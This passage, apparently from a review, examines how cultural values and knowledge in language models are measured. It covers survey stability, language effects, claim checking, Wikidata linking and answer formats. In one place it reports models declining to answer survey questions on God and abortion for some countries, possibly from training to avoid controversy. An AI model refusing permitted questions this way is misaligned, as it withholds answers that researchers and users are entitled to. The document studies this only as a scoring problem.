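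The figure of 49 out of 117 needs some care, because adding the two spreads is a strict way to combine them. If each is 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, but treating them as independent sources of noise gives √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85, which would pass. The ratio also depends on which models are in the study. If they all gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would push it above 1. It therefore measures how well the survey distinguishes these models, not whether it can show that a model is closer to Japan or Jordan.

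The broad pattern was more robust than the exact positions. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, including those from Chinese developers. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so they could not tell whether the pattern would hold in other languages.

### The same question in eight languages

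Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked whether a model has one set of answers or a different set for each language. They used questions from the European Values Study that human translators had put into eight languages, which reduces the risk that differences between languages come from poor translation. Each question had five options, which for most questions ran from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Combining the 120 possible orders of the options with eight languages, two kinds of label and three ways of ending the prompt gave 5,760 versions of every question.

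More than 30 open models answered ten questions, and the seven most consistent answered another 14. Even Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent of the seven, gave its most common answer to a question only 59% of the time on average. This rose to 77% when the answers were grouped into agree, neutral and disagree.

Labat and colleagues measured how much of the variation came from language by calculating how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the language removes all the uncertainty, which is one bit, if a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, but removes none if its answers vary in the same way in every language. After they adjusted for the number of variants, language was more informative than option order in all seven models.

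The effect depended heavily on the question. In every language, all seven models most often rejected the idea that employers should favour men over women. When asked whether work should come before leisure, Llama-3.1-70B most often agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. Answers about the duty to have children or to care for ailing parents also varied by language. Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output may have made answers about discrimination uniform while leaving those about work and family largely unchanged, but they did not test this.

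They also did not compare the answers with those of people who speak each language. A model that answers differently in Czech and French may have learned a real difference in values, or it may just be inconsistent. In their study of everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues asked about four societies both in one shared language and in each society's own, to help separate the effects of language and country.

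Some newer models are much more consistent across languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 97.9% of the Swiss votes tested, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. Such results may not carry over to other questionnaires. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that differences between languages persisted when the wording or the instrument changed, but their size, and sometimes their direction, varied.

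### Choosing between two courses of action

Didenko and colleagues published GYROval in September 2026 as an attempt at a more stable test. It describes a situation and offers two defensible courses of action, rather than asking for opinions. In an invented example, a son wants to train as a nurse but his parents expect him to run the family shop, and the model must choose between his wish and theirs. There is no answer key. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative rather than obedient, or secular rather than sacred, depending on the axis.

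The 224 situations cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of value. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. Because every model gets the same mixture, no single theme or role dominates its score. Twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the test in English. Eleven of them also took it in Russian and at a second temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

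Didenko and colleagues then checked whether the models stayed in the same order when conditions changed. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every condition produces the same ranking. For random rankings, it averages 1 divided by the number of conditions.

| What changed | Conditions | W expected by chance | W, obedient to emancipative | W, sacred to secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
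| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All these values are well above chance, but they measure the stability of rankings, not scores. Across all models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when they acted as agents. A score therefore means little unless we know which mix of roles produced it. The rankings were stable mainly at the extremes, and some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places between roles.

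In an earlier study by Didenko's group, switching language often changed a model's answers more than switching models did. Didenko and colleagues credit the improvement in their later study mainly to the use of situations, but they also changed the theory, the questions and the models, so the cause remains uncertain.

Stable rankings do not show that the test measures values. The two options always appeared in the same order, and the emancipative or secular choice came second in 129 of the 141 situations that an automatic check could classify. A program that always picked the second option would score 91% on those situations, in either language and at any temperature. Even a weaker tendency to pick the second option would raise a model's score in every condition and help keep its rank stable. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but no record survives of its size or which models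 it tested. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test on some models with the options swapped.

In four open models, they also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each end of an axis. Adding one of these patterns to a model's processing reversed between 50% and 100% of its choices, which they take as support for the test's validity. But because the order of the options was fixed, a pattern that represented only "second option" could have had the same effect.

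No people have taken the test, so nobody knows where Russians or Americans would fall on its two axes. It is also unknown whether a model's choices on the test predict what it does elsewhere. In earlier work cited by Didenko and colleagues, Kovač and colleagues found that the values models expressed correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

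## Open generation and how it is scored

When a model writes its own answer, it also selects what to include. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, asked models for children's stories and changed only the nationality of the child. In one pair of stories, an American boy called Tommy lives in a small town, while an Indian boy called Raj lives in a small village. The prompt gave a topic and a nationality but not where the child should live. Open generation can therefore show that a model puts an Indian child in a village by default, which a closed item testing facts about Indian villages would not reveal.

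Free text also shows how a model hedges. In 2024, Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4, when giving short answers, tended to list many possibilities or refuse to answer if it seemed to have little information about the topic. A model that must pick one of four options can do neither. Omissions can be seen in free text too, such as when a reply about a present in Indonesia never mentions the custom of opening it later.

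Scoring such text is the hard part. The LLM-GLOBE study used a jury of language models, but several other methods rely less on a model's judgment of answer quality.

### Matching short answers to local lists

For short answers, a program can compare the model's words with what local people said. Myung and colleagues did this with BLEnD's lists of local answers, leaving out questions that three or more people could not answer. They asked the model each remaining question once directly and once with an instruction to answer as a person from the country. The program removed accents and reduced words to their basic forms, then marked a reply correct if it matched any answer on the local list. A country's score is the average over the two prompts.

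By this measure, the 16 models tested in 2024 averaged 79.22% on questions about the United States in English and 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Language alone does not explain such gaps, since GPT-4 scored 31.63 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when both sets of questions were in Korean. Its answers about North Korea were often true of South Korea instead, and reviewers marked 18.33% of the sampled wrong answers as unnatural because they contained words used only in South Korea.

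The method is weak because the list is short and the program matches answers literally. If a fifth of residents would name a snack, a list from five people will lack it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the model will get no credit for naming it. A snack that one resident in ten would name is missing 59% of the time. The scoring can also be too generous, because an answer from one person earns as much as an answer from all five. Such programs also miss correct word forms, as they did with the Persian answers at SemEval, so part of the low score in Amharic may come from the matching rather than the models.

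### Checking long answers claim by claim

For *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 51,700 culturally specific questions in 23 languages. One of them, originally in Kirundi, is "Why was the first king of Burundi called Ntare (Lion)?" A good answer takes at least a paragraph, so it can't be scored against a list of short answers, such as names of snacks. The researchers took questions from web forums in widely used languages and hired native speakers to write them in languages with little online text, such as Fijian and Kirundi.

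Claim checking breaks a paragraph like that into statements small enough to verify. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the steps in VeriScore, a widely used program of this kind. A language model extracts the verifiable claims from the answer, a search engine looks for evidence on each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. Two fractions then go into the score:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

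recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. Suppose that K is 12 and three models explain how people in Burundi celebrate a wedding:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | Score |
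|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Long | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Without recall, the short answer would score higher because it makes so few claims. But recall measures only how many supported claims an answer contains, not which facts they cover. An answer with twelve correct facts about the food and nothing about the bride price gets full recall. K is also the median number of supported claims in the answers of all the models tested, so it does not increase to account for a part of the ceremony that every model leaves out.

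Arora and colleagues found more factual errors in answers to culturally specific questions than in answers to questions with the same answer everywhere. Claim checking works well for errors that a search can expose, such as a wrong date, but poorly for unwritten customs, because a true claim about what a family in rural Burundi does may have no web page to support it. A program that marks such a claim as unsupported penalises the model for local knowledge. Researchers can test how many real errors claim checking finds by having readers mark the faulty passages.

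### Having native speakers rate the answers

An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024), had about 1,500 questions and described the human ratings in more detail. Native speakers of English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi read answers by Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B in random order. Each language had ten culturally specific questions and ten general ones. Raters marked mistakes in each answer, judged its factual accuracy, noted significant omissions and gave it one of five grades from "unusable" to "excellent". They then ranked the three answers and explained the ranking. Each question took a rater 20 to 40 minutes.

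GPT-4 Turbo received the top grade for 59% of its answers, Claude 3 Opus for 43% and Mixtral for 15%. Whether a question was culturally specific mattered mainly for Claude, which received the top grade on 56% of general questions and 32% of culturally specific ones. All three models are now old, but the reasons for the grades still matter. Arora and colleagues predicted the grades from omissions alone, which accounted for 74% of the variation, and from factual problems alone, which accounted for 56%. Checking only the claims in an answer would therefore miss much of what these readers cared about.

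Those percentages probably make both predictors look better than they are, because the same person noted the omissions and gave the grade in one sitting. A reader who already dislikes an answer will find more missing from it. The study also had only one rater per language, so Arora and colleagues drew no conclusions about individual languages.

The gap between the two kinds of question is hard to attribute to culture alone, because their topics also differed. The culturally specific questions were often about history, religion and customs, and the general ones about science and health. All 12 errors that raters reported about dates, names and events were in answers to culturally specific questions. One answer gave the wrong launch year for India's Nifty share index, which is more a factual mistake than a failure to understand India.

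### Linking named things to Wikidata

Few research teams can hire people to read thousands of answers in a dozen languages. MAKIEval, an automatic framework from 2025, avoids that cost by analysing only the things a text names, such as dishes or garments. A program finds these names in the model's text and links each to its entry in Wikidata, a free database that lists names for the same thing in many languages. "Satay" in an English reply and "sate" in an Indonesian one link to the same entry, so researchers can compare the replies without translating them.

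MAKIEval has four measures of the things a model names. Granularity is how fine-grained they are, since "soto ayam" (a chicken soup with turmeric) is more informative than "soup". Diversity is how varied they are, and cultural specificity is how far they belong to the culture in question. The fourth measure is how much they overlap when the model is given the same prompt in different languages.

A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose a researcher asks a model several times, in English and in Indonesian, what to cook for a family lunch in Indonesia. The English replies name rendang three times, satay twice, and gado-gado, soup and spaghetti carbonara once each. The Indonesian replies name rendang and soto ayam twice each, and satay, gudeg, pecel and sayur asem once each. With the simplest version of each measure, the scores are:

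| Measure | Calculation | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | specific dishes / different dishes | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Diversity | different dishes / all mentions | 5/8 = 0.63 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Specificity | Indonesian dishes / different dishes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

Carbonara raises granularity and diversity but lowers specificity, so what improves a model's score on one measure can lower its score on another.

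The overlap is the number of dishes that appear in both languages divided by the number that appear in either. Rendang and satay appear in both. There are five different dishes in English and six in Indonesian, so the total is 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 and the overlap is 2/9, or 0.22.

MAKIEval's overlap for the larger models was also about 0.2. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.2 on this measure means that only a third of the items on each list are also on the other. An overlap this low can come from chance as well as from models knowing different things in different languages. A model that knows the same 20 dishes in both languages and names five at random each time would have an average overlap of about 0.15. To interpret 0.2, a researcher needs to know the overlap between two batches of replies in the *same* language. Language matters a great deal if that overlap is 0.6, but hardly at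 all if it is 0.25.

The method also depends on what Wikidata contains. A dish that people cook in only one district may have no entry, and then the model gets no credit for naming it. What the text says about a dish doesn't affect the score either, so a reply that recommends pork rendang for a Muslim wedding scores the same as one that recommends beef rendang.

### Changing only the nationality

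Bhatt and Diaz compared a model's texts with one another, so they needed no list of correct answers or database. Besides the stories, they used prompts of the form "Explain elections to an Indian person in English", covering 345 topics and 193 nationalities. They collected five replies per prompt from six models, all now outdated: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Gemma models, two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

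Word edit distance measures how much two texts differ. It is the smallest number of word additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Turning "Raj played near a mango tree" into "Tommy played near an apple tree" takes three replacements in six words, so the distance is 0.5.

Some of this distance is unrelated to nationality, because a model rarely writes the same story twice. Bhatt and Diaz therefore also compared the five replies to each prompt with one another. For every model and both tasks, texts varied more across nationalities than within one, and stories varied more than explanations.

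To see what had changed, they looked for words that were frequent for one nationality and rare for others. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children included "raj", "temple" and "peacock", and its explanations of politics for Germans included "bundestag". *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) found similar changes in stories by models that process pictures as well as text. The foods in those stories included jollof and pierogi, and the Indian names included Priya and Arjun.

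When the wording shifts, the new words may still be wrong, and Bhatt and Diaz did not check whether they were. The words most typical of GPT-3.5's Nigerian stories include "simba" and "zuri", which are from Swahili, an East African language, although Nigeria is in West Africa. This measure counts them as adaptation just as much as "lagos". Many of the typical words are also first names, and Bhatt and Diaz note that the names are usually those of a country's ethnic majority.

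Bhatt and Diaz also compared a ranking of countries by how similar the model's texts were with a ranking by how similar the populations' survey answers were. The correlation was slightly positive for Hofstede's dimensions and slightly negative for the World Values Survey. They conclude that tests of a model's values do not predict how it writes for users. That goes further than the data, since they never gave the models a survey. They also compared the texts word by word, so two stories that both teach obedience to parents could share few words if one is about Raj and a peacock and the other about Hans and a forest.

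### When something is missing

All these methods handle what a text includes better than what it omits. Suppose a model writes a story about a birthday party in Bandung and mentions no presents. The model may not have learned the Indonesian custom, or it may have learned it but written a plot that didn't need a present. An Indonesian writer might also leave presents out, because Indonesian readers don't need to be told about them.

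A length limit can also cause omissions. Bhatt and Diaz capped explanations at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is only a few sentences. If an explanation of Indian elections doesn't mention the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the model may have reached the limit first.

An omission is more informative when the task calls for the missing item. Arora and colleagues' raters could fault an answer for what it left out because each question set a requirement. One rater praised GPT-4 Turbo for explaining everything a player needs to know about the card game Teen Patti, and an explanation without the betting rules would have been deficient. A request for a story about a party sets no such requirement. Even in a direct answer, a model may leave out something it knows, so a fault in the answer does not prove a gap in knowledge.

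Asking for several answers helps with part of the problem. If a model mentions presents in a fifth of its stories, a single story will lack them 80% of the time, but 20 stories will all lack them only about 1% of the time. If none of five stories mentions presents, the model could still be mentioning them in up to 45% of its stories, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 20 stories does, that limit falls to 14%.

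Repeated answers also distinguish a default from a passing mention. Rendang in 18 of 20 replies suggests that the model has one standard idea of Indonesian food, whereas rendang in two replies does not. But 20 stories without presents show only that the model rarely mentions them. To judge whether that is odd, researchers would need stories by Indonesians on the same prompt. If three of 20 such stories included presents, a model with none in 20 would not be clearly different. To find out whether the model knows the custom, researchers would have to ask about presents, and then the mention would no longer be spontaneous.

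### Settings that move the score

The way a model's next token is chosen affects which answers sampling can reveal. In 2024, Arora and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Repeating the prompt then gives essentially the same answer, so a dish that is almost as probable as the top choice may never appear. Higher temperatures produce more of these alternatives and tend to raise diversity, so diversity scores are comparable only at the same temperature. Bhatt and Diaz's broad findings held at both 0.3 and 0.7.

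A prompt's detail and wording also affect the answer. In the 2024 version of CaLMQA, questions from web forums averaged 254 bytes and often included background about the asker's situation, while those that native speakers wrote for less common languages averaged 75 bytes. A model answering in German therefore often had more context than one answering in Fijian, regardless of how well it knew either language. Bhatt and Diaz added "in English" to their prompts because GPT-3.5 otherwise often replied in the main language of the reader's country, such as Spanish for a Mexican reader.

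Refusals and failures can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on how researchers count them. In CaLMQA, 31% of Mixtral's answers in the less common languages contained words such as "sorry" or "understand", often in a statement that it could not read the question. If those answers count as wrong, the score combines gaps in cultural knowledge with failures to read the language. Leaving failures out can be just as misleading. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of answers in the wrong language, 0.81%, but that rate excluded the many questions in less common languages for which it returned only an error message. A model that refuses 30 questions out of 100 and answers 50 of the rest correctly scores 50% with the refusals included and 71% without them.

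## The same items asked in several formats

A closed test about food and a set of free answers about weddings differ in too many ways to show how format affects scores. Some researchers therefore keep the questions the same, or nearly the same, and change only how the model has to respond. They have done this for knowledge, values and norms, and each time the format changed the results by more than many of the differences between models.

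### Removing the options from Indonesian questions

For *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write questions in Indonesian and Sundanese about food, places, customs, history and everyday activities. Each question has five options, and the writers had to make one of the wrong ones tempting. A 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo chose the right option for about 90% of the Indonesian questions. When Putri and colleagues gave it 100 of these questions without options or further instructions and marked the replies by hand, its accuracy fell to 75%.

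Some of the 90% must come from lucky guesses. With five options, a blind guesser is right 20% of the time, so the correction used earlier for CulturalBench gives:

(0.90 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.875

Blind guessing therefore explains only 2.5 of the 15 points between the two formats.

Partial knowledge could explain more. If GPT-4 Turbo also chose the right option for the 75 questions it answered correctly in its own words, it must have chosen correctly on 15 of the other 25 to reach 90. That is 60%, three times the rate expected from blind guessing. It seems to have known enough about those questions to recognise an answer it could not produce.

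The options may also have indicated which country the model should think about. Most of its wrong free answers were too general and not specific to Indonesia. On a question about which song people must sing during the moment of silence at a flag ceremony, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right song from the list but gave a wrong answer without it. A list of Indonesian songs makes the setting obvious, whereas without the list the model must infer it from the language and the ceremony. Branco and colleagues found that an instruction to assume a Portuguese context more than doubled one model's score, so a similar instruction, which Putri and colleagues did not try, might have recovered some of the 15 points here.

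The size of the drop is also uncertain. A score of 75 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66% to 82%, so the drop could be between 8 and 24 points.

### Choosing and explaining Igbo customs

The drop was much larger in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026). The Igbo are a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. The researchers wrote 296 questions about topics such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Each question has a four-option multiple-choice version and an open version, which the model must answer in two to four sentences.

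Each of the 888 wrong options represents one of four misunderstandings, so a wrong choice can show how a model misunderstood the question. An option may apply Western assumptions (292 options), describe only the surface of a custom (256), substitute a Yoruba or Hausa custom (174) or repeat a generalisation about Africa (166). For example, one proverb means that people share resources within the extended family first and the nuclear family second. The Western option recommends equal individual portions, "disregarding family hierarchies, to promote absolute egalitarianism".

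The eight models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, several Llama models and AfriqueQwen 14B, which has extra training in African languages. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. A native-speaking linguist scored the models' open-ended explanations for 59 of the questions, each asked in three combinations of English and Igbo. On these questions, Gemini chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, and 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

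Guessing explains very little of this, because GPT-4o mini still scores about 83% on multiple choice after correction for blind guessing among four options. Two other features of the study probably contribute more.

The wrong options seem too easy to reject, at least in English, where even LLaMA 3 8B Lite, a small model, chose correctly 96.8% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about the Igbo could probably rule out "absolute egalitarianism" as the lesson of a traditional proverb. Showing models the options without the question would be a simple check. Chiu and colleagues did a cruder version of this for CulturalBench, but Uzor and colleagues report no such test. High scores also leave few errors to classify by the four types of wrong option. GPT-4o mini scored 98.2% in English, or about five wrong choices in 296 questions. The study doesn't report which types the models chose. To interpret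 such a breakdown, readers would need to know how often each type appears among the wrong options, since a model that picked wrong options at random would choose a Western one a third of the time.

The scoring of the open answers was also very strict. The linguist, who was the study's only human rater, could give 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy, with 1 for an answer that was partly accurate or superficial. GPT-4o mini's average of 0.062 over 177 answers implies that four answers received a 2, three a 1 and 170 a 0. The linguist was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may be why 1s are so rare.

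Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the other models' answers as an LLM judge, and it gave GPT-4o mini an average of 0.67 for accuracy, a third of the available marks. One human scorer and one LLM judge are too few to show which scores are closer to what Igbo readers in general would think, but the gap between the formats is large with either set of scores.

Another possible problem is that one published sample question asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death. Uzor and colleagues say that they put exactly the same question in both formats, so the version without options would refer to a list that isn't there.

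The measured effect of language also depends on the format. LLaMA 3.3 70B's multiple-choice score fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo. This drop may mostly reflect trouble reading the options rather than lost access to knowledge of Igbo culture. The model's open answers were almost always wrong in English too, so it had demonstrated hardly any such knowledge to lose.

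Gemini's results show the opposite pattern. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 99.2% in English to 98.1% in Igbo, but the average accuracy score of its open answers rose from 0.24 to 0.78 out of 2. Multiple choice could not have shown such an improvement, because Gemini was already close to 100% in English.

A format can also fail for purely technical reasons. GPT-OSS 20B often used up its 300-token limit on reasoning before it gave a letter, and 60.5% of its multiple-choice replies were empty. Uzor and colleagues had to count these as wrong because the provider had withdrawn the model before they could repeat the test with a higher limit. When GPT-OSS 20B answered, it was right 97.0% of the time.

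### Survey questions with fewer constraints

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, conclude that a freer format brings a model's answers on values closer to those of a population. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire, with answers for Germany, Bangladesh and the United States.

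The model answered the same survey items under four levels of constraint. The first level required it to choose an option, the second to choose from the same options in reverse order, and the third to take a position in its own words. The fourth let it answer however it liked. GPT-4o then converted the free answers into points on the survey's scale, and two of the researchers reviewed the conversions.

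The World Values Survey part has only ten questions. The researchers calculated a hard score, which counts exact matches with the country's answer, and a soft score, which also gives credit for near misses. A single answer therefore moves a model's hard score by ten points. Averaged over the five models and three countries, with prompts in English, the scores are:

| | Options | Options reversed | Own words, position required | No constraint |
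|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard score | 43.3% | 35.3% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| Soft score | 66.8% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

The soft score differs by 3.5 points in the claimed direction, but the hard score differs by 3.3 points in the opposite direction. Reversing the options lowered the hard score by 8 points, a larger change than removing all constraints produced, but changed the soft score by only 0.5 points. The drop in the hard score fits the order effects that Khan and colleagues found.

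The results for Hofstede's questionnaire look more favourable at first. For each country, Kabir and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's scores on the six dimensions and the population's. The averages over the five models, again with prompts in English, are:

| | Options | Options reversed | Own words, position required | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
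| Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| United States | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Letting the models answer more freely brought their answers much closer to those from the United States. For Germany, the correlation rose from negative to almost zero, and for Bangladesh there was no difference overall. The effect also varied by model. For Bangladesh, removing the constraints raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.61 to 0.89 but lowered GPT-4's from 0.43 to 0.29.

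In Bengali, the average correlation for Bangladesh fell from 0.38 with options to −0.22 without constraints. Kabir and colleagues noticed that the models' free answers in Bengali often lacked detail or reasons, so the converter had little information to use. A closed item needs only a number or a letter, so it may be the fairer format when a model writes poorly in a language.

Kabir and colleagues also compared the models' ordering of the three countries on each dimension with the ordering in the survey data. With three countries, a random order matches the survey's a sixth of the time. Five models, six dimensions and two formats of each kind give 60 comparisons for the closed formats and 60 for the free ones, so chance alone would produce about ten perfect matches in each group. The closed formats produced seven and the free formats 14, but 14 is not far above chance.

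Refusals are harder to interpret. When allowed to, the models often declined to give a definite answer about the importance of God or the acceptability of abortion in Germany and the United States, describing these as private matters. They did not do so for Bangladesh or the Philippines, a country the researchers added as a check. Kabir and colleagues think this accurately reflects societies that value individual choice. But Germans and Americans who took the World Values Survey answered these questions, so refusing does not resemble their behaviour. The models may instead refuse because they were trained to avoid taking sides on topics that are controversial in those countries.

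The wording of the prompts changed along with the format, so even a clear difference between levels would not show that the missing options caused it. A better test would keep the wording fixed, use many more questions and have people convert the free answers.

### Ratings and decisions

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) also concluded that open answers were preferable, but for a different reason. They compared four American and four Chinese models, all now old, on the nine dimensions of GLOBE, a survey of 17,370 people in 62 societies. One dimension is performance orientation, which is how much a society encourages and rewards improvement.

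In the closed format, a model imagined working at a company and rated statements from the GLOBE survey from 1 to 7. In the open format, it made a decision and explained it in under 100 words. In one prompt, for example, it chose between awarding bonuses by merit and paying everyone in the same role the same amount. The two formats use different items, so their results can only be compared dimension by dimension.

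The Chinese models averaged higher than the American ones on all nine dimensions when they gave ratings, but the American models averaged higher on five when they gave open answers. On gender egalitarianism, for example, the American models averaged 3.77 and the Chinese models 4.23 with ratings, compared with 6.83 and 6.23 with open answers.

Karinshak and colleagues trust the open answers more than the closed ones. In the closed format, GLM-4, a Chinese model, gave high ratings on almost everything, while GPT-3.5 mostly gave low ones, which suggests that the two models tend to use the scale differently. The models' answers were more alike in the open format, which the researchers find more plausible because the models were probably trained on similar text.

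That argument is partly circular, since models could have different values despite similar training. The resemblance may also come from the scoring. Four models, two American and two Chinese, judged every open answer, and a formula fitted to human ratings combined their scores. It gave GPT-4 a weight of 0.619 and Claude 3 Opus 0.433, but Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b weights of almost zero. The combined scores therefore depended almost entirely on the two American models, although the formula predicted human ratings well on 72 answers that were not used to fit it.

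The closed results may contain a simpler error. In the sample item, 1 means strong agreement that a company puts order and consistency before experimentation, but in the results 7 means the strongest tendency to avoid uncertainty. Karinshak and colleagues say that the numerical answers needed no further scoring step. If they did not reverse such answers, they would have counted agreement as disagreement.

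The American models' figures fit this explanation. Their average for performance orientation was 2.35, which becomes 5.65 when reversed, much closer to American respondents' 6.14. Reversal brings these models closer to Americans on seven of the nine dimensions. It brings the Chinese models closer to Chinese respondents on only two, so the explanation remains uncertain, but the way the researchers coded the ratings may be part of why the American and Chinese models changed places between formats.

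*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* describes a newer method that uses only open-ended writing, on the grounds that people seldom ask an assistant to rate a statement from 1 to 5. This brings the test closer to ordinary use, but the scorer then strongly influences the result, as it did in the GLOBE comparison.

### Who has to follow a norm

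A model needs to apply each norm to the right people as well as state it correctly. A ban on torture applies everywhere, while a rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice does not. In November 2026, *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction with 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its 3,323 norms comprise 975 universal norms, from sources such as human-rights treaties and safety benchmarks, and 2,348 local ones from 49 countries.

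The models judge the same norms in three closed formats. In the first, a model labels each norm as universal or specific to a culture. In the second, it chooses among four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". In the third, it considers the four countries one at a time and says whether the norm is specifically tied to each, so each norm requires four answers. For a local norm, the four countries are the one it comes from, a neighbour from the same region and two from other regions.

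The formats give very different pictures of the same model:

| Error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: universal norm called local | 70.0% | 0.5% | 25.1% |
| Labels: local norm called universal | 3.4% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Six options: universal norm not called universal | 19.5% | 18.4% | 3.8% |
| Six options: local norm called universal | 5.4% | 1.8% | 11.5% |
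| One country at a time: universal norm tied to a country | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| One country at a time: local norm tied to a wrong country | 10.7% | 33.0% | 3.0% |
| One country at a time: local norm denied to its own country | 52.2% | 34.2% | 77.6% |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the main error reverses between formats. With labels, most models mainly err by treating universal norms as local, an error that reaches 70% for GPT-4.1. When the models judge one country at a time, that error almost disappears, and they instead extend local norms too widely, which reaches 33% for Llama 4 Maverick.

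Part of the reversal is arithmetic. A label gives the model one chance to make a mistake about a local norm. Judging countries one by one gives it three, because Liang and colleagues count an error if the model says yes to any of the three wrong countries. If a model wrongly says yes 12% of the time for each country, and its errors are independent, the share of norms with at least one error is:

1 − 0.88³ = 0.32

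A modest error rate per question thus produces errors on almost a third of all norms. Llama 4 Maverick's actual errors were less evenly spread. It answered yes for the neighbour on 24.7% of local norms and for at least one of the two distant countries on 21.4%. These figures put its error rate per wrong country between 15% and 23%, depending on how often it answered yes for both distant countries. That is well below 33% but well above the 3.1% of local norms that the model labelled universal, so counting explains only part of the difference.

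The meaning of the error also changes. A model that links the chopstick rule to both China and Japan has marked it as shared by two countries, not as universal. That is correct, because Japanese etiquette forbids the same thing. The test would still count it as an error if the answer key gave China as the rule's source and Japan as a wrong option. Some apparent overextension may therefore be correct knowledge that the answer key leaves out, especially for neighbouring countries.

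GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of universal norms as local but tied only 0.2% of them to any of the four countries it was asked about. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a norm can be local without belonging to any of those four countries. The prompt may also have lowered the model's labelling score, because it defines universal norms as applying broadly "across most human societies", while the benchmark defines them as binding on everyone. Someone might believe that a rule of medical research should bind everyone and still doubt that most societies follow it.

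The most common error in the third format, which the headline comparison leaves out, was answering no when asked about a local norm in the country it belongs to. All 21 models did this for more than a third of local norms. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of wrong yes answers and the highest rate of wrong no answers, while the Llama models were at or near the other extreme on both. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how readily they say yes. The question encourages caution, because a yes means both that people in the country follow the norm and that people in most other places do not.

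A similar counting problem affects the comparison between neighbouring and distant countries. To test whether models confuse similar cultures, Liang and colleagues take the error rate for the one neighbouring country in each question and subtract the combined rate for the two distant ones. In the six-option format, the result is negative for eight of the 21 models, which the researchers attribute to the format. If the distant rate is halved to give an average per country, all 21 models choose the neighbour more often than a distant country. With this correction, models confuse nearby cultures more often than distant ones across the formats.

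### From labels to verdicts

For a fourth task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that each misrepresent one of the norms by presenting a universal norm as local, presenting a local norm as universal or attributing the norm to the wrong country. The tested models had to say whether each statement was culturally accurate and why. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each response corrected the error, avoided the question or was harmful. A response counted as harmful if it accepted the error or added a new one.

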